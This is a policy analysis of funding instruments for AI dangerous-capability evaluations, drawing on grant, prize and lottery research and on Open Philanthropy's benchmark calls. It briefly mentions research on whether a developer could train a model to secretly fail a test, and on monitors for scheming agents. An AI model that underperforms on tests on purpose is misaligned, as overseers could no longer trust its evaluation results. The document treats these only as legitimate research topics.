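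Gross and Bergstrom (2024) later showed in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that paying for results can also discourage risk. When a project fails, the people handing out rewards often cannot tell whether the researcher took a risk or did too little work. To encourage hard work, they have to reward success more than failure, which makes safe projects more attractive. In one numerical example, the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves lead to about 19% less scientific output than the maximum. Much larger rewards for major discoveries would close the gap but leave the scientists worse off, because their livelihoods would depend more on luck.

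The problem goes away in their model if effort is visible, because researchers can then be sure of their pay even when a risky project fails. This is encouraging for elicitation research, where detailed records let a funder see how many runs a team made, which tools it gave the model and how much computing it used. The funder could therefore pay a team that tried hard but failed to raise a score, and that failure is itself useful information.

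### Prizes followed by contracts

A prize might produce an excellent test that nobody then runs. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) study a buyer who needs someone to invent a product and then someone to supply it. The buyer cannot see how hard the inventor works. Several firms, including the inventor, could supply the product, and each knows its own costs better than the buyer does.

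If the buyer knows every firm's costs, it should pay a cash prize for a good invention and hire the cheapest firm to supply it. If each firm's costs are private, the inventor's reward should be mainly the follow-on contract. The buyer should favour the inventor in the bidding if the invention is valuable, put it at a disadvantage if the invention is poor, and add cash only if the invention is very valuable. This works because tilting the buyer's best auction slightly towards the inventor costs the buyer almost nothing but noticeably raises the inventor's expected profit.

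Chile and South Korea do something similar by giving firms that propose innovative projects a credit in the later bidding. Suppose the team that designed a cyber range bids $300,000 a year to run it, and a rival bids $290,000. With a $20,000 credit, the funder treats the designers' bid as $280,000 and hires them. It pays $10,000 more that year than the rival bid, and future designers have a stronger reason to build something good.

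The main version of the model assumes that the buyer can verify the invention's value. When the buyer cannot write that value into the rules, Che and colleagues find that it should favour the inventor whenever it uses the invention at all. This is risky advice for evaluation, because a funder that can't recognise a bad test might pay its designers to run it for years. The model also ignores that the designers would have little reason to publicise the test's flaws.

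### Five evaluation jobs

None of this theory was written for AI evaluation, but a funder can ask the same questions about the work it wants done. Rough answers for five common jobs follow.

| Job | Can the funder specify the result? | Instrument favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Building a cyber test range | The software, yes; its validity, no | Contract, after a grant for the design |
| Learning whether low scores reflect poor elicitation | No | Grant, perhaps with a prize |
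| Running an uplift study | The procedure, yes | Contract |
| Retesting every new model | Yes, while the test remains valid | Contract |
| Finding flaws in a published evaluation | The kinds of flaw, yes | Bounty |

A contract for a cyber range can list the number of machines, the weaknesses to plant in them and the monitoring software, and the funder can refuse to pay if the range doesn't work. But a range can meet every requirement and still test the wrong skills. Deciding which skills matter is open-ended research, so a funder might first give a grant for the design. Azoulay and Li also favour grants for research infrastructure, so their framework is ambiguous about ranges that many evaluators would share.

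Elicitation is the clearest case for a grant. Nobody can say in advance what a general solution would look like, and everyone who relies on test scores would benefit from one. Part of the problem suits a prize, since a funder can offer to pay anyone who raises a given model's score on a given test by, say, ten percentage points. A winning entry would prove that the original score was too low. But if nobody won, the funder would not know whether the model had reached its limit or the prize had been too small to attract serious effort.

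Nobody knows the result of an uplift study beforehand, but the funder can specify how many participants to recruit, how to assign them at random and which task to set. It can then contract for a completed study, whatever the finding. A prize would be a poor choice because participants are expensive and rewarding large uplift would encourage teams to look for it. The first study in a new area may still need a grant, since someone has to work out which tasks can safely stand in for the dangerous ones.

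Retesting is the most routine of the five jobs and the best fit for Che and colleagues' model, under which the team that developed the test would get an advantage in the bidding. However, the model covers only one invention and one follow-on contract, so it doesn't address how long a contract should last when the test may saturate within a year, or how to keep skilled staff between AI model releases. Azoulay and Li argue for investing in people and infrastructure, which suggests paying for an organisation as well as for each round of tests, but their argument doesn't establish how much to pay.

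Bounties work well for finding flaws because the funder doesn't know who will spot a wrong answer key, and checking a report is usually much easier than finding the error. Entrants also risk little, since someone who spends an afternoon searching and finds nothing has lost far less than $400,000. Economic theory gives little guidance on how much more to pay for a fatal error than for a minor one. Bounties work less well for deeper objections, such as a claim that a biology test measures general knowledge, because the judges would have to settle a scientific dispute before paying. And if people can use AI agents to generate plausible reports in bulk, checking them could cost more than the bounties.

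Later sections take up how grants, prizes and tightly specified awards have performed in practice, which does not always match the theory.

### The difficulty of specifying a valid test

Prizes and contracts work best when the funder can describe success. For dangerous capability evaluations, a full description would have to include how to tell whether a test is valid, which is one of the main things the field doesn't know. A funder who could fully specify a valid test of whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon would already have solved much of the scientific problem.

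Netflix could judge its prize entries by comparing predicted ratings with real ones. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has no equivalent data, and nobody should produce it by letting novices try to build a weapon. If a funder offers a prize for the test that best matches a substitute, such as expert opinion or an existing benchmark, teams will optimise for the substitute, and the winning test could reproduce its weaknesses.

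A funder can avoid part of this problem by specifying properties that a valid test should have. It could require independent reruns, error estimates and a ranking of models that agrees with the results of a safe uplift study. These requirements would rule out many bad tests, but a test could meet all of them and still miss the danger. The funder could also set a deadline and have a panel choose the best entry, which allows a vaguer goal. The panel would then have to recognise a valid test, and the funder might find no entry good enough.

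Carnehl and colleagues consider a grant more compelling than a prize when the goal is vague. This seems right for most validity research, although reviewers still have to guess which proposals will lead to better tests. A grant lets the funder wait for the research before committing to a definition of success. Once a grantee has shown that a particular kind of cyber range predicts performance on real networks, the funder knows enough to write a contract for more of them.

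## Grants for questions that researchers choose

Most scientific grants let researchers choose the question and leave the definition of success open, but researchers still have to persuade a funder to pay for the work. They write a proposal, other scientists score it, and the funder pays for the best ones. A few years later, the winners apply for renewal. Each step influences what researchers attempt. Most of the evidence concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which spends more public money on biomedical research than any other American agency.

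### What researchers propose

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and unanimously disliked the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) reports that he spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. The project succeeded, and the NIH renewed his grant in 1984. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed.

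A customer with a contract could have held Capecchi to the first two projects, so his story partly supports grants. But he later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if strong results hadn't arrived in time. Many scientists in his position would have taken the advice to keep to those two, and we rarely hear about the ones who ignored such advice and failed.

NIH applicants have to plan experiments years ahead and reviewers want to see preliminary results, so many grantees propose work that is already well advanced. The equivalent for an evaluation team is to propose another benchmark in a format it has published before. A study of whether its earlier benchmark measured anything useful is harder to propose, because the team has no early results to show and the findings might embarrass it.

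Researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers reject, according to an older estimate cited in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016).

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Boudreau and colleagues studied reviewers by helping to run a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a ten-point scale. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had not appeared together in earlier papers.

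The most novel fifth of proposals received lower scores, but among the rest, slightly more novel proposals scored higher. Reviewers therefore seem to like new ideas up to a point, which fits the common complaint that grant panels are too cautious.

This finding is weaker than it looks, though, because the study assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty. The estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores, with adjustments for topic, format and the applicant's record. After these adjustments, a proposal at the top of the novelty scale scored 2.7 points lower than one at the bottom. Without any of them, the difference was 0.25 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

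The study's result on expertise is firmer because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. The likelier reason is that experts notice more problems, as rivalry did not seem to explain the gap.

This matters because most proposals for dangerous capability evaluations cross disciplines. A cyber range proposal read by three security specialists would be at a disadvantage against one read by three generalists. The funder can have the same mix of specialists read every proposal, or adjust the scores. Excluding everyone with a stake in the outcome would be a mistake in such a small field. Azoulay and Li describe a study of NIH panels in which reviewers favoured their own fields but were also much better informed about them.

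Reviewers also disagree with each other. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports on a government team's experiments with research funding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of average scores was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. A standard formula relates the consistency of an average, *R*, to that of a single reviewer, *r*, when there are *k* reviewers:

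R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

An *r* of about 0.18 fits both figures. Reaching a consistency of 0.9 would then take about 40 reviewers per proposal, which no funder can afford. So when two proposals have similar scores, their order is largely luck. Adding reviewers also doesn't correct prejudices the reviewers share.

Averaging reviewers' scores also means that a proposal that excites one reviewer and annoys another can lose to one that mildly pleases both. Azoulay and Li point to venture capital firms, which often make an early-stage investment if a single partner will champion it but want broader agreement for larger, later ones. An evaluation funder could similarly fund a $50,000 pilot of an odd elicitation method if one reviewer champions it, but require consensus for a large uplift study.

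### What winning changes

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) estimated what an NIH grant achieves by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. These applicants are nearly alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the money. A grant led to only about one additional publication over five years. However, some of the rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere, so the study underestimates how much a grant achieves compared with no funding at all.

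*Early-career setback and future career impact* made a similar comparison and found that, in the first five years afterwards, 16.1% of narrow losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of narrow winners' papers. The comparison covers only people who went on to apply for or receive NIH grants, so if the less able or less determined losers gave up, those who remained would look unusually good.

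Lotteries provide a cleaner test. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots among shortlisted applicants. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. With so few people, the publication result is compatible with anything from a third fewer papers to 39% more.

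None of these studies measured whether the papers were right or whether the grants led researchers to better questions. They also come from fields where a good applicant can usually try another funder. Evaluation teams probably have fewer alternatives, so whether a project happens could more often depend on a single grant.

### The Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence that grants can change what scientists attempt concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US nonprofit that supports leading biomedical researchers. Its terms differ from those of a standard NIH grant in many ways at once.

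| | Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder selects | A person | A project |
| How researchers enter | Their university nominates them | They apply |
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| First renewal | Lenient | Unforgiving of failure |
| Feedback | Detailed, with annual scientific meetings | Uneven, and none between reviews |

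Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended mainly on funders such as the NIH. They dropped scientists with no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes appointees in publications, funding and other characteristics.

The study's preferred estimate is that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper. Their topics also changed more after appointment.

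The failures matter because they would be hard to explain if the institute had merely picked stars and taken credit for their work. But its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Hughes scientists were already publishing more in the years just before their appointment, and statistical matching cannot fully correct for what the judges saw in them.

Even if the appointment did cause the change, no one can say whether the longer term, the lenient first review, the freedom to change projects, the feedback or some combination was responsible. The money might explain a lot, since Hughes scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. Prestige probably explains little, because a separate study found that an appointment only slightly raised citations to work the scientist had already published. The blogger at Nintil calls the effect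 "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a programme for a narrow elite can grow. Azoulay and colleagues are also unsure how easily the programme could expand.

The institute was more lenient at the first review, ending 15.5% of appointments then and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had achieved more were significantly more likely to pass the second review but not the first.

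The benefits also took years to appear. The two groups had similar publication records for the first three years after appointment, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged the programme on its first three years would probably have cancelled it.

### Size, length and interruptions

The Hughes study can't separate the effect of grant length from everything else. Myers and Tham (2023) tried to do so in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* by surveying professors at large US research universities about how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work.

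Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing work, while smaller ones encouraged them to explore. Neither size nor length affected how much attention they would give to accuracy or reliability. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

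In a second exercise, Myers and Tham estimated how professors trade money against time. They assumed that a grant of amount *A* lasting *D* years is worth

v = αA^γ D^(1−γ)

to a researcher, where α is a scaling constant and γ measures how much money matters relative to time. Their estimate of γ was about 0.8. The amount a researcher would give up for one more year is then roughly

((1 − γ)/γ) × (A/D)

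For a five-year grant of $1 million, this comes to 0.25 × $200,000, or $50,000, the same as Myers and Tham's figure for the average researcher. Professors would therefore give up an extra year of funding for a fairly small sum.

The survey makes it doubtful that grant length was the main reason for Hughes's success, although people don't always predict their own behaviour well, and a slightly longer grant is a much smaller change than a Hughes appointment. The survey is also discouraging for a funder that hopes to get careful evaluations just by giving people more time. The professors did not expect longer grants to make them more careful, and few staff at evaluation nonprofits have anything like tenure. A funder that wants rigour would have to attach conditions to the money.

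Laboratories do seem to lose staff when there are gaps between grants. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked NIH payments to tax records. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days in laboratories with a single standard NIH grant, the chance that an employee was no longer working in the US rose by three percentage points, or 40%. The Hughes institute reduces this risk by paying for two more years after it ends an appointment. An evaluation funder has at least as much reason to do so, because AI companies can hire its grantees' staff as soon as funding looks uncertain.

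### The cost of competing, and partial lotteries

Competing for grants takes time from the people a funder wants to support. If 100 evaluation teams each spend three weeks on a proposal and 15 win, the field has spent 20 team-weeks of skilled work for every grant awarded. Reviewing the proposals takes more time. The losing teams may learn something from writing their proposals, but the field has too few people to spend much time learning this way.

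One response is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Nobody then has to rank proposals that reviewers cannot reliably tell apart. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded grants of up to £10,000 this way since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality check and enter the draw. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose by the same amount, from 13% to 19%, so the lottery seems to have raised their share of awards mainly by changing who applied.

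The British Academy's partial lottery also attracted about 70% more applications. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. Even if each application is now quicker to write, the additional applications could cancel much of the time saved. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the funded research turned out. After running its own simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit judged the evidence insufficient to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

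*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out a flaw in the usual lottery design, which gives every proposal above the quality threshold the same chance, so a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. A funder can avoid most of this problem by funding the clearly strongest proposals outright and drawing lots only among those ranked near the point where its budget runs out.

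A small lottery of this kind seems worth running for evaluation research, mainly because it would show what the grants achieve. The funder could follow winners and losers and check whose tests proved sound. This would take time, since even 88 researchers in New Zealand were too few for a precise answer.

Faster review may be worth more. When the UK Metascience Unit had applicants review each other's proposals, decisions came 53–65% faster than usual, saving about three months. A developer might release a new model in that time. But applicants in a small field would be judging close rivals, and some proposals would contain attack details that should not circulate. The method therefore suits work on statistics or validity better than work on biological weapons.

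### Proposals written with AI

Generative AI makes proposals easier to write, but experts still have to read them. Fluent writing and a thorough literature review used to be weak evidence that applicants knew their subject and cared about the project, but now they provide very little.

UKRI, the UK's largest public research funder, responded with changes from October 2026. It plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards, have applicants review each other's proposals more often, and test whether its staff can reject weak proposals at the start. It will also run an AI system on past applications and compare the results with reviewers' decisions. UKRI has not said how much of the growth in applications comes from AI. The British Academy's figures don't isolate AI's effect, because its lottery began in the same year that ChatGPT appeared, and either could have brought in more applicants.

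A half-hour interview is a better remedy than asking for more preliminary results, which would strengthen the bias towards safe projects. Someone who has thought hard about elicitation can explain what they would try if their first three ideas failed, whether or not an AI model drafted the proposal. Funders should also be careful with AI reviewers, because a system trained to reproduce past decisions would reproduce any prejudice against novelty in them.

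### A five-year grant when models change every few months

NIH grants awarded between 2008 and 2014 took an average of 15 months to produce a first paper, according to *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*. AI models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it in less time. A five-year grant to build a particular benchmark or study a particular model would therefore be a poor use of money.

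Some questions will still matter when new models replace the current ones, such as whether performance on a cyber range predicts performance on a real network. Answering that question takes time, because researchers have to find network owners willing to take part, recruit experts for comparison and repeat the work when the first range turns out to be too easy. They also need to be free to abandon a range that isn't working, and a project grant with fixed deliverables would discourage them from doing so.

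Elicitation research needs freedom to change direction even more than it needs time. A team might start with prompts, find that further training works better, and then have to start again because a new model responds differently. If the team had promised its funder a library of prompts, it would have to deliver something useless or break its promise. A lenient first review, like the one Hughes investigators get, would let the team report that an approach had failed and try another.

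Frequent model releases help research on prediction. Suppose a team forecasts whether each new model will cross a capability threshold, and a relevant model appears every three months. A one-year grant covers four forecasts. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time, so a good record would be weak evidence of skill. A five-year grant covers 20 forecasts, and a guesser would get at least 15 right only 2% of the time. Successive models resemble each other, so 20 releases provide less evidence than 20 independent trials, but still far more than four releases do.

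A long grant should fix the question and leave the models, tasks and methods to the researchers. The funder could hold back part of the budget for computing and expert time, since nobody knows in the first year what testing a model will cost in the fourth. It would also have to accept that there may be few papers by the first review. The review could check whether the team has tried something new, recorded its failures and stayed on the subject. Staying on the subject matters because work on elicitation can easily drift into making models more capable.

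Few evaluation researchers have the kind of track record that Hughes judges rely on, so choosing people to fund for five years is risky. A funder could begin with many small pilot grants of six months to a year, which the survey by Myers and Tham suggests are also better for exploration. It could then offer longer support to those who asked good questions and reported honestly what went wrong, including people whose pilots failed.

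## Targeted calls for proposals

A targeted call for proposals is a grant competition limited to a subject the funder has chosen. Without one, a funder may wait years for a researcher to propose the study it wants. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for several prominent tests of AI models through such a call. Whether a call changes the direction of research depends on who applies. If all the applicants were already working on the subject, the funder gets more of that work but draws no new researchers to it.

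### The price of a new subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move a biomedical scientist to a new subject. It uses the NIH's targeted calls, each with its own budget and review panel. NIH staff told Myers that they issue calls largely to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also press for research on particular diseases, but the staff rarely limit a call to one topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, they included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens.

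Myers measured the distance between a scientist and a call by comparing the call's objectives with the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison relies on an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight

w(j,x) = λ(j,x) × √(1/f(j))

where λ depends on how many times the document mentions the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is then

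S(a,b) = Σ w(j,a) × w(j,b)

summed over all topics. Rare topics count for much more than common ones. If λ is the same, a shared topic found in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as one found in one in 100.

Myers then modelled a scientist's decision to apply as depending on similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals. A generous call attracts more rivals, which offsets part of its appeal. Across 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the scientist applied in about one in 1,800. In several versions of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by only 0.02 to 0.05 points.

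The abstract of Myers's working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closely related next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the virologist would want four times the expected funding to choose that project over the dengue one.

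The NIH pays a much smaller premium than that. Its targeted awards were about 9% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. So the calls presumably attract mostly people who are already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

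The fourfold figure could be too high for AI evaluation. If the NIH's gaps exist because scientists find those subjects dull, part of the extra money compensates them for the dullness rather than for moving further from their current work. Biomedical scientists also need equipment, and a single item often costs more than $100,000. An AI researcher who changes subject mostly needs new knowledge and computing time, which probably cost less.

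The same pattern probably holds in AI evaluation, although no one has measured it. A team that builds coding benchmarks can move to hacking benchmarks using much the same skills. Running an uplift study with 200 novices would be a much bigger change, so a funder may do better to approach people who already run clinical trials or design educational tests. Myers's measure would place these people far from AI evaluation because they use different vocabulary, even though their methods are close to what the field needs.

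Targeting does not seem to reduce the quality of research. Before applying, scientists who answered targeted calls had published about as much as other applicants (17.3 papers as first or last author, against 17.5), and afterwards they published slightly more than the others (10.3 against 9.0). Winning either kind of grant had a similar effect on the standing of the journals scientists published in. Myers concludes that the productivity of scientists who answer targeted calls may more than offset the extra cost of targeting.

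### When the money ends

Many researchers who won targeted grants went back to their earlier interests when the award ended, according to a summary of Myers's working paper by the American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group. Myers thought that lasting change would probably require much larger and more sustained funding. This is second-hand evidence from one working paper. A grant can still have lasting value when the researcher goes back. For example, a cyber range that a security researcher spends two years building remains useful if someone maintains it.

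Other people leave research altogether. Tham and colleagues studied interrupted NIH grants and found the largest effects among trainees. The Good Science Project reports that graduate students and postdocs in laboratories with a single grant became 6.1 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment. Relative earnings of all staff in those laboratories fell by 20%, so most of them had probably not left for better-paid jobs.

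Funders also change their minds. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund while still reviewing proposals for the fund's call. It updated its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting to warn that fewer projects than planned would receive money. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year learning a new subject has good reason to worry about such changes.

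### Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, opened two calls in November 2023 (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). One invited benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The other covered different ways to learn what language models might do in the real world, such as randomised trials, surveys and expert forecasts. Coefficient Giving reports that it awarded $25 million through the benchmark call, which closed in July 2024, and $2 million through the other, which closed two months earlier. About 93% of the money therefore went to benchmarks.

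The funder expected benchmark grants to be worth $300,000 to $3 million and last between six months and two years. These are short grants, and Myers and Tham's survey suggests that longer ones make researchers less focused on speed. Each team had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one AI agent on them. Open Philanthropy gave priority to three properties:

- **Construct validity.** Tasks should preferably come from real professions, with few artificial simplifications.
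- **Consequences.** The hardest tasks should take a typical expert at least a few hours, and an agent that could do them should clearly matter to the economy or to safety.
- **A continuous scale.** Partial credit and a range of difficulty should make progress visible before an agent completes the hardest tasks.

The eligibility rules did not require a human baseline or a comparison with performance outside the test. Open Philanthropy would also accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, hard to reproduce exactly or limited to 10 or 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to separate two similar models. This was still a reasonable trade, because a government could learn more from 20 realistic attacks than from the 812 tasks in WebArena, an existing benchmark that includes tasks such as finding the café nearest to a library.

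Several of the largest grants went to tests of hacking ability. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to a Stanford group led by Percy Liang, $2.1 million to New York University, $800,000 to Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, and $400,000 to a project at Straumli. These four grants account for a quarter of the $25 million.

Other teams tested whether AI could do research. According to Good Ventures, a Princeton group led by Arvind Narayanan received $863,143 from Open Philanthropy for a benchmark of AI research and development, and Boston University received $756,396 for a study of academic machine learning research. Open Philanthropy also gave $517,693 towards a data science benchmark led by José Hernández-Orallo and two other researchers.

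Liang was one of the outside experts who commented on a draft of the call. This is unsurprising in a small field and fits Myers's finding that calls mainly reach people already close to the subject.

### From grant to government test

Within about 15 months of the call's opening, the UK and US government institutes had used two of the resulting benchmarks to test models before release. One was Cybench. The other, Coefficient Giving reports, was LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills such as designing laboratory protocols and interpreting tables and figures.

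The funder acknowledges that both benchmarks measure precursors of dangerous abilities. Cybench, for example, does not directly test whether a model can find the kind of unknown vulnerability that elite attackers use. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* argued that nobody could draw a decision-relevant conclusion from tests like Cybench. One of the funder's staff replied that such tests are imperfect but useful proxies that already inform safety policies, though they need to be harder and more robust before people rely on them.

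The reply is persuasive for early warning. But two governments' use of these benchmarks shows only that the benchmarks were available and seemed useful, not that they were valid or that a score changed anyone's decision about a release.

### The broader call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's next call, open until April 2025, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million in three areas, one of which was new benchmarks. Applicants in that area had to link their tasks to a specific catastrophic threat and make them much harder than earlier ones. The funder expected suitable tasks to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also required teams to document their elicitation, but treated a human baseline as a bonus.

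The second area was the science of evaluation. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could train a model to fail a particular test without anyone noticing. It also invited proposals to plan uplift studies and bounties for beating the scores companies report. The remaining area was access for outside evaluators, including cryptographic methods that might let a developer prove a test result without handing over the model.

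Applying was quick. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form, expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, and aimed to reply within three weeks at each stage. A hundred teams could therefore submit the first form with about 100 hours of work in total, far less than scientists usually spend competing for grants. But most teams rejected at the first stage got no feedback, so newcomers to the field learned little from applying.

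### Why calls produce benchmarks

One explanation is that benchmarks are easy to propose and count. A team can promise 40 hacking tasks by June, and the funder can check then whether the team has delivered them. A team studying why elicitation fails cannot promise anything so definite.

The 2023 calls are a poor test of this explanation. Open Philanthropy accepted only benchmarks in the larger call, so the result reflects its choice. The small total for the companion call could mean that few good proposals arrived, or that Open Philanthropy never planned to spend much on it.

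The 2025 call is a better test because applicants could choose among three areas. A week before the deadline, one of the funder's staff said that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived and appealed for more proposals in the other two areas. This fits the explanation, but it also fits Myers's account of distance. Many potential applicants were already building benchmarks, some because the 2023 call had paid them to.

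The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If ease is the main reason, a funder can make validation equally easy to propose. For example, it could ask teams to compare models' scores on three named cyber tests with how the same models and 30 professionals perform on a realistic network. If distance matters more, the funder should recruit people from fields that specialise in measurement. A funder can afford to try both in the same call.

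Other funders' calls suggest that benchmarks need not dominate. The UK AI Security Institute asked for evaluations and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic's 2024 call covered tests tied to its own safety policy and tools for building evaluations. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, invited more basic research on AI safety.

The AI Safety Fund has issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects such as Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents and Faculty AI's automated tests of biosecurity risks. Of the seven listed projects, only FutureHouse's mentions benchmarks in its title. The mix looks quite different from that of the 2023 benchmark call, though titles are weak evidence of what a team will deliver.

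Coefficient Giving has also become more specific about what it wants from a test. Its *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, gave priority to AI evaluations credible enough that a positive result would clearly prompt action. One suggested project would test whether models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens. Applicants still have to work out what evidence would be convincing.

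### What happened to the funded tests

LAB-Bench quickly began to lose its usefulness. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or exceeded human performance in two of its five categories, and Coefficient Giving cited LAB-Bench as an example of a benchmark at or near saturation. Cybench has probably also lost much of its value for comparing the best models, given that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on the original ExploitBench. LAB-Bench and Cybench may still be useful for checking whether smaller or openly available models have caught up.

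Some teams received further funding. In April 2025 Daniel Kang received another $265,000 over two years to develop benchmarks for LLM hacking, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. This keeps an experienced researcher on the subject, and Myers's findings suggest that a single short grant may not. But a funder also needs someone to check whether existing benchmarks work, and this grant pays for developing them.

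Such checks can be cheap. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $70,000 in March 2025 for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the FrontierMath problems. The grant, about one-fortieth the size of the Stanford cyber grant, also covered testing to ensure that the benchmark captured models' full abilities. It did not prevent the errors that Epoch AI later found in the problems, so a benchmark with a human baseline still needs an audit of its problems.

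Targeted calls can also fund larger studies that are not benchmarks. Open Philanthropy gave another Stanford group $880,000 over two years for a large experiment on how well AI agents generate ideas for machine learning research. That is about as much as it paid for several of the benchmarks.

A funder could reserve part of the call's budget for follow-up once the tests are in use. Four per cent of the $25 million would have been $1 million, enough for 14 grants the size of Epoch AI's. Independent teams could have used that money to audit the tasks, collect missing human baselines and recommend which tests to repair or retire.

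## Prizes and bounties

A funder pays prizes and bounties after it has seen the work, whereas in a targeted call it pays before it has seen any tests. Economists distinguish inducement prizes, which reward meeting a stated goal, from recognition prizes, which reward past work. A bounty is a small fixed payment for each accepted item, such as a test task or a report of a flaw.

| | Inducement prize | Recognition prize | Bounty |
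|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Teams that can pay their way until the deadline | People whom a committee already knows | Individuals with a few spare hours |
| **Who bears the cost** | Entrants, most of whom win nothing | Whoever funded the original work | Contributors of rejected items, and the funder, which has to check everything |
| **What gets neglected** | Upkeep of the winning entry, and anything the rules leave out | Newcomers, and subjects close to the winning one | Whether the items add up to a good test |

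Good evidence on prizes is scarce. In a review commissioned by Open Philanthropy, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found only one study, on farm machinery, that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation.

### A century of farming prizes

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for new technology from 1839 to 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, analysed nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. Prize committees like fashionable subjects, where inventors might have produced more patents anyway. But the society set some prize categories by strict rotation, regardless of fashion, and the effect on patent quality was clearest in those categories. In one estimate, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. Brunt and colleagues also concluded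 that inventors had not simply switched from other inventive work.

Medals mattered more than prize money, even though entrants spent about three times as much on development as the prizes paid. Winners could presumably recover the rest by selling machines to farmers who had heard about the medal. A team that builds a public test of hacking ability has no such customers. It might gain a reputation that leads to another grant or a job offer, but those rewards go mostly to people already in the field.

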